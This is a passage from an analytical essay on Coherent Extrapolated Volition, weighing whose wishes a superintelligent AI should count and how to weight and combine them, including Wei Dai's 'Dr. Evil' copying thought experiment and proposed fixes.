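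Another weakness of the argument from error is that leaving a group out can also make a mistake permanent, since its members then have no say in whether the program ever lets them in. Arbital answers that if humanity's extrapolated wishes would not include mammals, then including them was not right. This answer will persuade only someone who already accepts that extrapolated human wishes determine what is right.

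Elsewhere the article suggests letting the builders' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the result, which would offer some protection if other people's wishes turned out to be horrible. But the same check could protect the builders from animals' wishes, so it doesn't justify including strangers while excluding other mammals. Only the political reply distinguishes between them. Humans fund the project, decide whether to let it go ahead, and will get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world, while other mammals do none of these things. "Everyone alive" is also a simple line for humans to agree on.

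The dead are harder to exclude on any other ground. Their wishes would be less alien than those of mammals or extraterrestrials, and some of them contributed, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. The article again relies on a political argument. The extrapolated people can include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, if most of them think it would be fair, and he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if they never do.

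### People who cannot protest

If people count because they can make trouble, it is not obvious why infants should count, or tribes that have never had contact with the outside world. Arbital would include both, along with any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom the AI could bring back. The article gives four reasons:

- Ignoring powerless living people seems much nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones.
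- These people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the program left them out.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

The first two reasons are moral, and the political reply was supposed to make moral reasons unnecessary. If presence in the future were enough to be counted, many animals would be counted too. The point about relatives is political, and it works well for infants, since very few parents would accept a base that left out their children. It doesn't work for an uncontacted tribe, because the relatives of its members haven't heard of the project either.

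Simplicity is the best of the four reasons for counting the powerless. To exclude them, the builders would need a test of power, and factions would argue over who passes it. A government could claim that a neighbour's peasants have no more influence over AI than a baby. Counting uncontacted tribes avoids that argument, and so few people live in them that everyone else's influence on the result barely shrinks.

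Children are a much larger group, and counting them favours some countries over others. Nearly half of Niger's people are under 15, compared with about one in nine of Japan's, so counting children raises Niger's weight relative to Japan's by roughly two-thirds. Japan could object that an infant has hardly any wishes to extrapolate, and that its adult wishes would depend heavily on the upbringing the program simulates. But excluding children would anger parents in both countries, so the objection is unlikely to succeed.

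Some philosophers also speak for animals and would include every sentient being in the base from the start, because they see a real risk that an AI serving only humans would cause enormous suffering. In *CEV*, a critic concerned about suffering goes further and doubts that the project should succeed at all. CEV might do more harm than good, the critic thinks, if it made "paperclipping" less likely, meaning a future in which an AI turns everything into something worthless such as paperclips. Such a future might contain far less suffering than one directed by humanity's extrapolated wishes. Someone with this view prefers disaster to the agreed settings, so a fair share for every human gives them no reason to support the project. People like this are probably too few to stop it, but they show that excluding powerless beings can still lose the support of living people.

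Defenders of the simple base reply that each exception will lead to demands for more. If vegans may add animals to the base, believers may demand that God's wishes count infinitely, others will want votes for trees or their ancestors, and the parties will never reach agreement.

### The case for minds like ours

The strongest claim to inclusion may belong to beings that are not human but think much as humans do. *Moral Alignment*, a 2025 forum post, takes up Ronen Bar's idea of building AI to be a positive force for all sentient beings. In the discussion of the post, a commenter said the one serious problem with CEV is that "only humans get to be a source of values". The commenter did not want to give a mollusc an equal say. But if only a quarter of a society's thinking, feeling members were human, it would clearly be wrong for the AI to consult only that quarter and help everyone else only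 as much as the quarter wanted.

Another participant replied that this confuses morality with game theory. In this participant's view, people include others whose cooperation they need, and humans are the natural coalition because they control what the AI will care about. Animals can still do well because some humans in the coalition care about them.

This is the plainest form of the political reply, and in the imagined society it would favor counting nonhumans too. If three-quarters of the members were not human, they would presumably run many of the society's factories, laboratories and armies, and no human coalition could safely leave them out. The participant accepts something close to this in a footnote, which allows that the coalition might include powerful AI systems that people are cooperating with. So the political reply supports counting only humans as long as only humans have power.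 It gives no reason to count humanlike minds that are weak or that don't exist until after launch.

The critic eventually granted that living humans might be the only base people could agree on, but still thought that choice morally wrong. The two sides still disagree about whether the base could be widened later. Defenders would leave the question to extrapolated humanity, because it will be wiser and have plenty of time. The critic worries that extrapolated humanity might never give anyone else a vote, and that by then nobody could force it to.

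The participants also disagreed about how far the political reply supports equality among humans, because a bargain among people who need each other's cooperation would probably give heads of state and AI company employees more than an equal share.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

Even if everyone accepts one equal share for each living human, a faction can gain by changing how many living humans there are. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story on LessWrong, shows how.

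It is 2045, and Dr. Evil is losing a years-long race against the Singularity Institute to build the first machine intelligence. The institute is running its final tests and will start CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software, but his emulated brains think too slowly to help him catch up.

Someone whose AI project is behind may not need to catch up. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives equal weight to every human, and an uploaded human surely counts as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, they would outvote everyone else. If he had storage for only a few hundred, they would be too few to do so.

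Before the launch, Dr. Evil gets around the storage limit by compressing the copies. A trillion identical files take up little more room than one, because the computer can store the content once and note how often it repeats. The AI might refuse to count identical copies as separate people, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share nearly all their information, so a trillion of them just fit.

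The rest of humanity, about eight billion people out of a total of 1,008 billion, holds 0.8% of the weight. A few hundred copies would have given him less than a ten-millionth of it. How much he could do with his majority depends on how the program combines wishes. A strong objection from the original eight billion might stop some of his plans, but he could at least block anything they wanted.

Dr. Evil doesn't need to seize the project or finish first. He wants the institute to succeed, because the promise of equal weight makes copying himself worthwhile. If every faction with the technology copied its members too, whoever had the most storage would get the largest share, so the equal-weight rule would in practice favor the wealthy.

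Some readers thought the plan was self-defeating. One of them, dclayh, argued that each copy would want to rule and object to being ruled by the others, so their wishes would cancel out. JoshuaZ answered that they would not if Dr. Evil merely wants some Dr. Evil in charge, or wants to destroy the world. Others hoped that extrapolation would reform him. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, saw little evidence that knowing more and thinking faster would remove a desire for status.

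Scott Alexander proposed that the AI deter mass copying by committing to destroy all the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them. Wei Dai asked whose values would favour such a commitment, since Dr. Evil would already have 99% of the weight when the AI considered it. Alexander agreed that the idea would not work after the fact. Because the AI cannot consult humanity before it knows whom to count, the programmers must write any protection into the initial dynamic themselves.

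Wei Dai meant the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that people should satisfy everyone's preferences, weighting each person's equally. Shulman pointed out that the story is a problem for any theory that requires counting people.

### Births, killings and upbringing

Nobody can copy a human mind yet, but factions can already change the count in other ways. A government could encourage large families. As a commenter on *Hacking the CEV* noted, Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagrees with him.

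Killing outsiders is a very inefficient way for a small group to gain a larger share. A group of 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, could double its share by adding about 82 million members, but it would have to kill four billion outsiders to get the same result. Killing makes more sense against a particular minority whose strong objections would block what the killers want. Raising birth rates is safer but takes decades, which is probably too slow for a faction that expects a launch within a few years. Copying would be fast and could be secret.

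A faction could also change what people want, by indoctrinating them or even altering their brains. Extrapolation gives some protection against indoctrination. If a government has lied to its citizens to make them hate their neighbours, the program works out what they would want if they knew the truth, and much of the hatred may disappear. Extrapolation gives less protection against changes to what people enjoy or whom they love, because those changes need not depend on a false belief.

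### Choosing an earlier date

The simplest fix is to count only the people who were alive on some date before anyone had a reason to cheat. A commenter called Alexandros suggested the date when the idea of CEV first appeared, which would be 2004. Dr. Evil's copies would not be counted, because he would have made them after that date.

But by 2026 this rule would exclude everyone under about 22, roughly a third of the people alive. Many of them are old enough to serve in armies and write software, and the excluded group grows every year that the launch is delayed. The rule would keep imaginary copies out of the count, but it would also give this very large group a grievance.

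The builders would also have to decide whether to count people who have died since the cutoff date. If the program still counts them, killing an opponent does not remove his vote, but the AI has to reconstruct the wishes of more than a billion dead people. If the program drops them, a faction can still remove opponents' votes by killing them.

Choosing an early date for the count also favours some groups over others. Another commenter pointed out that a count taken in 2000 favours groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000, that a count taken in 1900 favours those that grew before then, and that it is hard to see where to stop. It is also hard to explain why Dr. Evil's way of multiplying is less legitimate than all the earlier ways.

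A recent date might work better if the builders announced it only after it had passed. Nobody outside the project could prepare for it, and it would leave out only the youngest children, whose parents would still have votes. But insiders would know the date, or could choose one that suited them. Outsiders would have to trust the insiders, and may not want to. One reader who suggested running CEV in secret to prevent cheating added that he would suspect any organization that did so of hiding something sinister.

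### Ignoring deliberate changes

Gunnar Zarncke wanted the program to ignore any deliberate change in population, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. Jiro objected that nobody proposes to add a few million Carthaginians to make up for the ones Rome killed. Zarncke replied that Rome was not trying to manipulate CEV, and that societies eventually stop holding people responsible for their ancestors' crimes.

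This narrower rule depends on motive, which is often mixed. A government that pays people to have children may want workers, soldiers and extrapolated votes. An innocent person can also distort the count as badly as Dr. Evil. One commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing one hypothesis, planning to merge them once one finds the answer. If CEV starts before they merge, he has most of the votes.

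Zarncke also compared the count to an inheritance. In a simple will, a child born to an heir after the death gets part of that heir's share and takes nothing from the other heirs. If the program treated copies this way, Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would divide one vote between them, and copying would gain him nothing. Sharing a vote seems the most promising repair, because it does not depend on motive and takes nothing from anyone who has not made copies. It becomes hard to defend only when copies have lived apart for a long time. After fifty years of different work, friendships and beliefs, two copies may differ as much as two siblings, and each could reasonably demand a full vote.

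### Discounting people who are alike

Other repairs depend on measuring how different two minds are. Blueberry suggested counting distinct hours of experience. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, about 34 years, would have a full vote, and a copy that differs by one hour would add 1/300,000 of a vote. Ten trillion such copies would count as about 33 million people, so Blueberry was wrong to think they would still overwhelm humanity. Dr. Evil would need about 2,400 trillion copies to match eight billion people. The rule makes cheating much harder but still possible. Applied to everyone, it would also give a 70-year-old ten times the weight of a 7-year-old.

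Blueberry also suggested discounting shared goals. One person's wish has a weight of 1, a second person with the same wish adds a tenth, a third adds a hundredth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 10/9. Dr. Evil's copies would then add almost nothing. But the wish of eight billion people not to be killed would also weigh only 10/9 as much as one man's wish to kill them.

Any rule that gives similar minds less weight also penalizes honest people who resemble one another. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two strangers. Tiiba compared a scheme for merging similar minds to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny sect of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Another proposal would give a mind less weight the more information a program needs to locate it in a compressed archive. PhilGoetz objected that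 measures of this kind could give insane people great weight and reduce each major religion to something like one voter. Members of a large religion would foresee this and could obstruct the project.

### Counting possible humans, or asking a panel

Another commenter proposed counting every human who could exist. Dr. Evil could not add to that number, because it already includes all possible copies of him and everyone else. Wei Dai replied that the program would then need a definition of "human" precise enough to pick out human minds from all possible minds. If the builders defined it by similarity to an example, they could get whatever result they wanted by choosing the example. If they used the average of all existing people, Dr. Evil could shift the average by copying himself. Alexandros suggested letting an AI learn the boundary from existing people without regard to their numbers. He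 thought this would defeat copying but not genocide, since a murderer could still remove a whole range of human variation from the examples. Counting all possible humans would also give living people no more say than imaginary ones, so living people would be unlikely to support it.

JGWeissman proposed first extrapolating the wishes of a small panel of moral philosophers and using them to decide how to weigh everyone else's. He thought choosing the panel would be far easier than choosing humanity's values, because the panel would decide only what was fair. But factions want to control the rule about who counts, and it would be much easier to pack or bribe a panel of a dozen philosophers than to sway eight billion people.

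### Leaving out digital people altogether

The bluntest defence against Dr. Evil is to count only biological humans. Blueberry proposed starting with naturally born adults who had no mental illness and no copies, and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. To be safe, he would also have left out anyone conceived by IVF. NancyLebovitz objected that such a rule would encourage prejudice, and that children may know things about their own needs that adults have forgotten. Blueberry's list would exclude every child on Earth and millions of people born through IVF, although none of them had attempted the kind of cheating it was meant to stop.

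A simpler rule that excluded only uploads (emulated people) would offend nobody today, because none exist, but it would become dangerous if they grew numerous and useful before launch. A commenter on the story warned that once the hardware is cheap, uploads with unusual values could quickly become a majority. If each had a full vote, whoever made the most copies would decide the future. But if they had no vote, the project would exclude beings who might by then run much of the economy. They would have the same reason to fight it that rival governments have to fight a project that counts only its builders.

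## How much each person's wishes weigh

Factions that agree on whose wishes to include can still fight over how much weight each person gets. The builders could weight everyone equally, or give more weight to the powerful, to people who contributed to the project, or to the wise and kind.

### Equal weight, and the influence it takes away

Yudkowsky defends equal weight by arguing that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not start out deserving a larger vote. Equal weight is also easy to state, and it would give most of humanity far more influence over AI than it has now.

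The Arbital commenter who invented Carol's and Dennis's rival weightings objects that equal weights shift influence from people who can do a lot to harm the project to people who can do little to help it. If the aim is to keep people cooperating, the natural approach is to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights instead give each person one share in about eight billion, which takes influence from "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator". Researchers can leave for a rival, investors can withdraw their money, and regulators can close a laboratory.

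The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and not wanting to be a jerk about it. The dictator could, for example, divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything as it is. People could fairly object to either, so not wanting to be a jerk does not by itself lead to equal weights. The commenter also anticipates the answer that a superintelligence will make everyone so rich that shares hardly matter, but thinks this is true only of people who want no more than happy, normal lives.

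The objection matters most for people with both real power and unlimited aims, such as a company founder with plans for the galaxy. Under equal weights, such a person gets nothing extra for cooperating. But the objection does not prove that equal weights would cause a fight, since an investor with modest wishes could lose nearly all his influence and still be content.

A reply under the comment predicts that the commenter will not be satisfied, and points to the article's sections on selfish majorities and on whom to include. The proposal in the first section would let contributors reject a result they found horrible, but would not restore any of their influence over other results. The second section relies partly on living people's ability to protest and withdraw support. Some people can protest much more effectively than others, so that argument seems to favor unequal weights.

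### Weight by power

Roko, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested that the builders might have to weight people's wishes by geopolitical power if the major powers got involved. He reasoned that a government able to stop the project would be unlikely to accept terms that would leave it much weaker.

Rough figures for four countries show how far the two weightings differ. The output figures are shares of world GDP in 2025 at market exchange rates. The computing figures come from a survey of known AI supercomputers published in 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI.

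| Country | Share of population | Share of output | Share of known AI supercomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 26% | 75% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| India | 18% | 3.5% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 0.2% | Part of the remaining 10% |

The survey covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the last column is much less certain than the others. If people had equal shares rather than shares that followed output, Americans would have about a sixth as much weight and India would have about five times as much. China would get nearly the same share in every column, so as a state it would lose little by supporting equal weights. The United States would have the most to lose, and it owns most of the known machines.

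Governments would also quarrel over how to measure power, because each would favour the measure on which it does best. If the builders adjusted output for local prices, China's share of world output would rise to about 20% and America's would fall to about 15%. Russia has about 2% of the world's people and output but nearly half of its nuclear warheads, so it would want warheads to count. Each government could back its preference with threats.

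It is also unclear who would receive a country's weight. If the United States had 26% and divided it equally among Americans, each American would count about thirty times as much as each Indian, but the president would still have only about six shares in eight billion. This division would offend most of the world while giving little to the person who decides whether to fight. To win over leaders themselves, the builders would have to give them large personal shares, which few leaders could defend in public.

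Power weighting would also encourage factions to build up their power before the count. If computing power earned weight, every government would have another reason to buy chips, and the race would move to an earlier stage. If the builders instead fixed the weights early, the weights would soon stop matching the power they were meant to reflect.

The International Monetary Fund allocates votes largely by economic size, but its allocation has lagged behind China's growth. China's economy is more than 60% as large as America's, yet China has about 6% of the votes and the United States about 16.5%. Changing the shares takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any change. A superintelligence that began with fixed power weights might preserve an old balance of power in the same way, for much longer.

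Weighting people's wishes by their power would, by definition, mostly disadvantage the weak. If the builders could measure power perfectly, the losers could not stop the project, however unfair it was. In practice, the losers would include nuclear-armed India and many AI company employees. A few engineers who think the weights are indefensible could leak the plans or sabotage the work.

### Weight by contribution

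Rewarding contributors gives people a reason to join an existing project instead of starting a rival one. An early project with little money could offer larger shares of the future to attract staff, much as a new company offers stock.

Arbital uses contribution weights only for the contributors' yes-or-no check on the result. It suggests mixing three measures: how much each person did, how much they could reasonably have expected to accomplish, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. These can favour different people. An investor who puts in $1 billion out of a fortune of $100 billion does well on the first measure and badly on the last. A junior researcher who gives up ten years of her life may score low on the first and high on the last. Someone who spent those years on a promising method that failed would do best on the second. Contributors would therefore have plenty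 of room to disagree about the weights even if they trusted one another completely.

Weighting people's wishes by their contribution to the project would give everyone outside it a reason to resist. Governments could tax the project, regulate it or take it over. Rival teams would have a stronger reason to race, since their members would get a large weight only if their own project finished first. To avoid this, the agreement would have to reward useful work at every laboratory, including those that lost the race.

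The article's example makes it hard to distinguish contributing from threatening. Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn merely decides not to oppose it, yet the article treats all three as sponsors. If not opposing the project counts as contributing, the people who could do the most damage contribute the most by doing nothing, and weighting people's wishes by contribution would amount to weighting them by power.

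### Weight by wisdom or kindness

In a question that Yudkowsky answers in the 2004 essay, Samantha Atkins suggests that a rare person or small group might have a better vision than humanity as a whole, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that the extrapolation is already supposed to find what people would decide if they were wise enough. Singling out the wise at the start would require somebody to say who they are.

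He considers three possible judges of who is wise and kind. Extrapolated humanity might decide by majority to give such people more weight, and the program would then follow humanity's definition, though he would dislike the result because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". The program could listen to people who consider themselves wise, which he thinks would be a mistake. Or the programmers could supply a definition, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy".

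But Yudkowsky concedes in passing that things might still turn out all right if al-Qaeda programmers selected their own wise men, provided the program extrapolated those men. This weakens his charge as a prediction about the result, but the charge is still a good reason to expect conflict, because outsiders would have to decide whether to fight before they knew how far extrapolation would change the chosen few.

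He also argues that if the best people are not good enough, the program would have to extrapolate them further, and if it can do that, he sees no reason not to extrapolate everyone. One answer is that extrapolation may work imperfectly. People who start out kinder may be more likely to end up kind, because they need to change less and so there are fewer chances for the extrapolation to go wrong.

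The LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* supports starting with a selected group, although it grants that all of humankind is the Schelling point. It argues against relying on one individual, who might be a psychopath, because that risk falls as the group grows. If 1% of people were psychopaths, a random group of a hundred would almost never have a psychopathic majority.

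However, a larger random group protects only against faults that few people have. If 80% of people were selfish at heart, a possibility Yudkowsky takes seriously, nearly every random group of a hundred would have a selfish majority. Avoiding this would require choosing the members deliberately, and outsiders would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Anyone who expected to fail a test of kindness would oppose it, and that might be most of humanity. People have good historical reasons to be suspicious. Southern American states used literacy tests, which officials applied unfairly, to keep Black citizens from voting. Britain gave many university graduates a second vote until the middle of the twentieth century, which was milder but still favored the classes that went to university. A kindness test would probably be harder to define than a literacy test and just as easy to abuse.

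### Starting equal and changing later

Defenders of equal weights point out that extrapolated humanity could later replace equal weighting with a more sophisticated scheme. Moving from unequal weights to equal ones would probably be harder, since people with extra weight could use it to block the change.

The reply answers worries about wisdom fairly well, because people who had learned more might well want to listen to the wise. It offers much less reassurance to a general or an investor, who would regain his influence only if eight billion people chose to restore it, and few of them would have any reason to. If he can obstruct the project today, the chance that they will be generous later may not be enough to stop him.

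In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, one participant doubted that powerful people would ever accept equal weights. The participant could not think of any negotiation that had ended by weighting everyone in the world equally, and noted that most democracies do not weight even their own citizens equally. In the United States Senate, for example, Wyoming has as many votes as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. The participant expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to settle on an improvised division.

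Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended equal weights because they are simple. He expects people to audit the instructions given to the AI, and simple instructions are easier to check. He also thinks that as the details get more complicated, factions become more likely to fight over which version to use, and then to race. He would accept another rule if it were even more obvious for people to agree on. He thinks any reasonable division is so much better than a fight over the world that he would not want to quibble over the details.

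But if nearly any division is better than a fight, the weak should also accept one that favours the strong. A president who knows this can demand extra weight and wait for everyone else to give way. The argument gives both sides a reason to compromise but doesn't settle how much either should concede. Another participant thought the existence of people who would demand extra weight was the best reason to insist on equality. Those who do not want a few leaders to take everything have the best chance of stopping them if they all make the same simple demand.

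Habryka also pointed out that much of the world is governed by something close to one person, one vote, so extending it to an AI would be a relatively small step. Another commenter answered that governments shared power with their citizens largely because they needed educated, free people to make the economy grow. China grew rich without becoming more democratic, although President Clinton and his allies had expected trade to make it so. If AI does most of the work, rulers may need their citizens even less. This suggests equal weights would be easier to negotiate before AI replaces much human labour.

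Others noted that governments do not hold referendums on when to use nuclear weapons. Habryka replied that a nuclear launch may require a decision in minutes, whereas nobody should have to choose an AI's values so quickly. The sceptic still doubted that the public would hear about the negotiations before they were over.

### What it means for wishes to weigh the same

Even if the powerful accept equal weights, the builders still have to define "equal", because there is no natural unit for comparing the strength of one person's wishes with another's.

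Economists and philosophers often describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The numbers represent which outcomes the person prefers and which gambles between outcomes they would accept. Multiplying all the numbers by ten, or adding fifty to each, leaves those choices unchanged. But if a program multiplies only Alice's utilities by ten before adding them to Bob's, it gives her ten times as much weight as before, even though her preferences are the same. "Equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody puts both sets of numbers on a common scale.

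Coherence makes this harder to avoid because it depends on how strong and clear each wish is. In Yudkowsky's example of a firm 10% offsetting a confused 60%, each firm wish counts at least six times as much as each confused one. A movement of zealots could therefore have influence far out of proportion to its size, even though everyone officially had the same weight.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compared several ways of putting preferences on a common scale in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). One method sets everyone's range, the distance from their worst option to their best, to 1. Another sets everyone's variance, the average squared distance of their scores from the mean, to 1. To do this, the program divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Cotton-Barratt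 and his colleagues prefer this second method because they think it comes closer to giving everyone an equal say.

How people's wishes are weighed can decide which group wins. In a hypothetical example, a religious group and a secular group of the same size must choose among four plans for a galaxy. The religious group wants shrines everywhere, while the secular group wants cities and doesn't mind a few shrines among them.

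| Plan | Believers' score | Secular group's score | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrines everywhere | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.38** |
| Cities with a few shrines | 10 | 100 | **1.10** | 2.24 |
| Cities without shrines | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Leave the galaxy empty | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both groups' scores run from 0 to 100, so equalizing the ranges gives their points equal weight, and the plan for cities with a few shrines wins. The believers' scores have a standard deviation of about 42, because they care a lot about one plan and little about the differences between the others. The secular group's standard deviation is 50. Dividing each group's scores by its standard deviation gives the believers' points slightly more weight, and the plan for shrines everywhere wins.

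The result also depends on how the builders list the plans. If they add a second, nearly identical version of shrines everywhere, with the same scores, the believers' standard deviation rises to about 47 and the secular group's falls to about 49. Under equal variances, the cities with a few shrines then win by 2.25 to 2.11, so listing the believers' favourite plan twice makes them lose.

Equal ranges avoid that problem but are very sensitive to extreme options. If the builders include a plan that the believers score at −900, the believers' range grows from 100 to 1,000, and their preference for shrines everywhere over mixed cities shrinks from 0.90 to 0.09. A superintelligence could create horrors far worse than anything people normally consider, and the builders would have to decide which of them to include.

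Such choices look more like mathematics than politics, as Yudkowsky hoped the settings would, but a movement devoted to one rare goal could still learn that equal variances tend to favour it and press for them. The builders could avoid some of these problems by measuring emotional intensity in the brain and using it as a common unit. But people who feel everything strongly would then count for more than calm people.

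### Weights that follow good predictions

The parties may also disagree about facts, such as whether extrapolated humanity will become more religious or less. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that such disagreements can make fixed weights a poor bargain for everyone.

Critch and Russell consider a machine that acts under contract for several parties with different goals and beliefs. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off, with each party judging by the beliefs it holds when it signs the contract. They prove that such a policy must, in effect, multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party assigned, under those beliefs, to what the machine later observes. Weight therefore shifts towards the parties that better predicted those observations.

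Suppose two parties start with equal weights. The first gives a 60% chance to an event that then happens, and the second gives it 20%. The machine then weights their goals three to one, so the first party has 75% of the weight and the second 25%.

Both parties can like this contract because it is a bet that each expects to win. Suppose the first party is 80% sure that extrapolated humanity will be religious, and the second is 80% sure that it will be secular. Each values a share of the future in proportion to its size. A fixed, equal split is worth 0.50 to each. If they instead agree to give 80% of the future to whoever is right and 20% to the other, each expects (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68, even though the future they are dividing is no larger.

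The al-Qaeda programmers expect humanity to come round to Islam, so they would prefer a contract that gave them extra weight if they were right over fixed equality. A secular rival would gladly offer that contract in exchange for extra weight if the programmers were wrong. Both sides would then have less reason to fight before launch.

The theorem concerns the beliefs people hold when they sign, but CEV later corrects those beliefs. By the time the program acted, the extrapolated selves of both sides might agree that one side had made a foolish bet. A faction that had assigned zero probability to what happened would lose all its weight and any reason to let the program continue. If its leaders foresaw this and still had an army, they might attack before the weights changed.

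The contract would especially hurt people whose governments had lied to them. North Koreans who trusted state television could see their wishes lose most of their weight, although extrapolation was supposed to protect them from such errors. Governments with large intelligence services and companies with the best forecasting systems would expect to do well. Equal weights would often have stripped these same factions of influence, so a contract that began with equal shares could return much of their advantage. A poor country that suspected this would have good reason to refuse the contract.

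## How wishes are combined, and what happens without agreement

Even if everyone accepts the base and the weights, extrapolated people will want different things, so the program needs a rule for turning their wishes into action and a fallback for when they can't agree. A faction that expects to be in the minority will look closely at both before deciding whether to fight.

### The coherence rule

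The coherence rule in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay weights wishes as well as counting them. A wish has more effect if people hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and opposition has less effect if it is "muddled", or self-contradictory. For example, a man's wish is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. Under this rule, 10% of people with a firm wish can block 60% whose wish is muddled.

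The rule also makes it easier to block an action than to take one, especially when wishes are extrapolated far from people's present selves. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

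Such a rule protects factions that mainly want to prevent something. A small religious community that wants to be left alone only has to block other people's plans for it, whereas a movement that wants shrines in every galaxy needs active support and has to overcome firm opposition. The rule also favors people who are content with the world as it is. If landowners and the landless disagree about dividing up the land, the AI leaves ownership unchanged.

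Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement, partly because he thought hatreds would cancel out. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Indians and Pakistanis, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so the two men's wishes add up. This works for pairs of enemies of roughly equal strength, but not for a small group that many larger groups dislike, because those dislikes add up too. Such a group would have to rely on wishes being easy to block.

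Arbital proposes that the AI act only on matters where people's wishes agree. It might stop a rogue AI from killing everyone, for instance, but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. If wishes agree on nothing, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, such as one that extrapolates further. They could try only a few, and if those also failed, the AI should give up rather than force an answer.

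### Letting a strong majority rewrite the rules

When Yudkowsky withdrew this rule from the initial dynamic, he still wanted people to compromise over the rules they live under, but not over the rules for making rules. A "sufficiently strong win" might therefore let the winners rewrite the whole program, though he did not say how strong it had to be.

His reason was that the builders would make mistakes, which might last forever if a small minority could block every correction. But any veto weak enough to avoid this problem is also too weak to protect a minority from a determined majority.

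In Yudkowsky's example of what could then go wrong, only 20% of people are nice, or would become so under extrapolation. The other 80% might pass a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would not harm the 80%, so they would have no selfish reason to oppose it. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky refused to rule out these outcomes in the code because he feared adding errors or forbidding something that made more sense than he realized.

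A minority that foresees this has a stronger reason to fight before launch. In the earlier example of two factions that could tolerate each other's rule, accepting the settings was worth 0.82 to each faction and fighting 0.63. With those values, a faction would fight if it saw about a one-in-four chance that a majority would rewrite the program into something as bad as disaster. The coherence rule would have reduced that fear, so withdrawing it made the program easier to correct but harder for minorities to accept.

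### A separate result for each person

One way to protect minorities is to give each person a separate result. The AI would follow each individual's extrapolated volition in that person's own life, and anyone who wanted to follow the majority could choose to.

Yudkowsky thinks a program that consults people only as individuals might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start. Somebody must decide how to divide the world between individuals and what they may do to one another. If the program only consults people separately, nobody has the authority to change those decisions, so any mistake in them is permanent. Extrapolated humanity could move from a collective program to an individual one but not back, so he calls the individual program a "one-way hatch".

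He also worries that a program that extrapolated an infant alone might turn it into a "super-infant", very capable but never recognizably human. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, because that plan exists only in its genes and its parents' minds. Some future civilization might see nothing wrong with creating a super-infant, but he does not want to settle the question by choosing the structure of the first program.

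Christian Rovner, a correspondent with libertarian sympathies, objected that a collective program could coerce people who wanted only to control their own lives. Rovner did not want to impose his libertarianism on anyone, and Yudkowsky answered that he should go one step further and not impose it on humankind. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he would be wrong to build a program that permits coercion. He had once been a strict libertarian but was no longer sure of that view.

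The one-way hatch is a good argument against fixing the boundaries between people forever, but it does less to reassure a minority, because only the majority can open it. If 80% of people enjoy ruling the other 20%, they can keep the program collective for as long as they like.

An unpopular sect would probably prefer separate results, since it could then live by its own rules whatever others thought. A movement that wants everyone to obey its religious law would prefer a collective result, and so might people who care about what happens to animals or artificial minds on someone else's property. Yudkowsky feared that the selfish 80% would let people do anything with their own computers. A careless individual program would allow nearly the same thing from the beginning. To prevent it, the builders would have to count minds created on those computers as individuals too.

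### A parliament of delegates

Arbital later turned to a bargaining procedure that lets minorities keep some influence. Bostrom (2009) first proposed it in *Moral uncertainty* for a person unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain, then vote. Someone who gives egoism 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate some income to a cause that matters greatly to utilitarians. In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories.

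An ordinary vote would let 51% of the delegates ignore the other 49%. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

This helps minorities. Suppose 90% of delegates want one plan and 10% want another, and each group values its own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. A compromise is worth 0.95 to the majority and 0.50 to the minority. If everyone votes for their own plan, the majority expects 0.90 and the minority 0.10. Both groups do better with the compromise, so they all vote for it. In an honest majority vote, the 90% would have no reason to offer a compromise.

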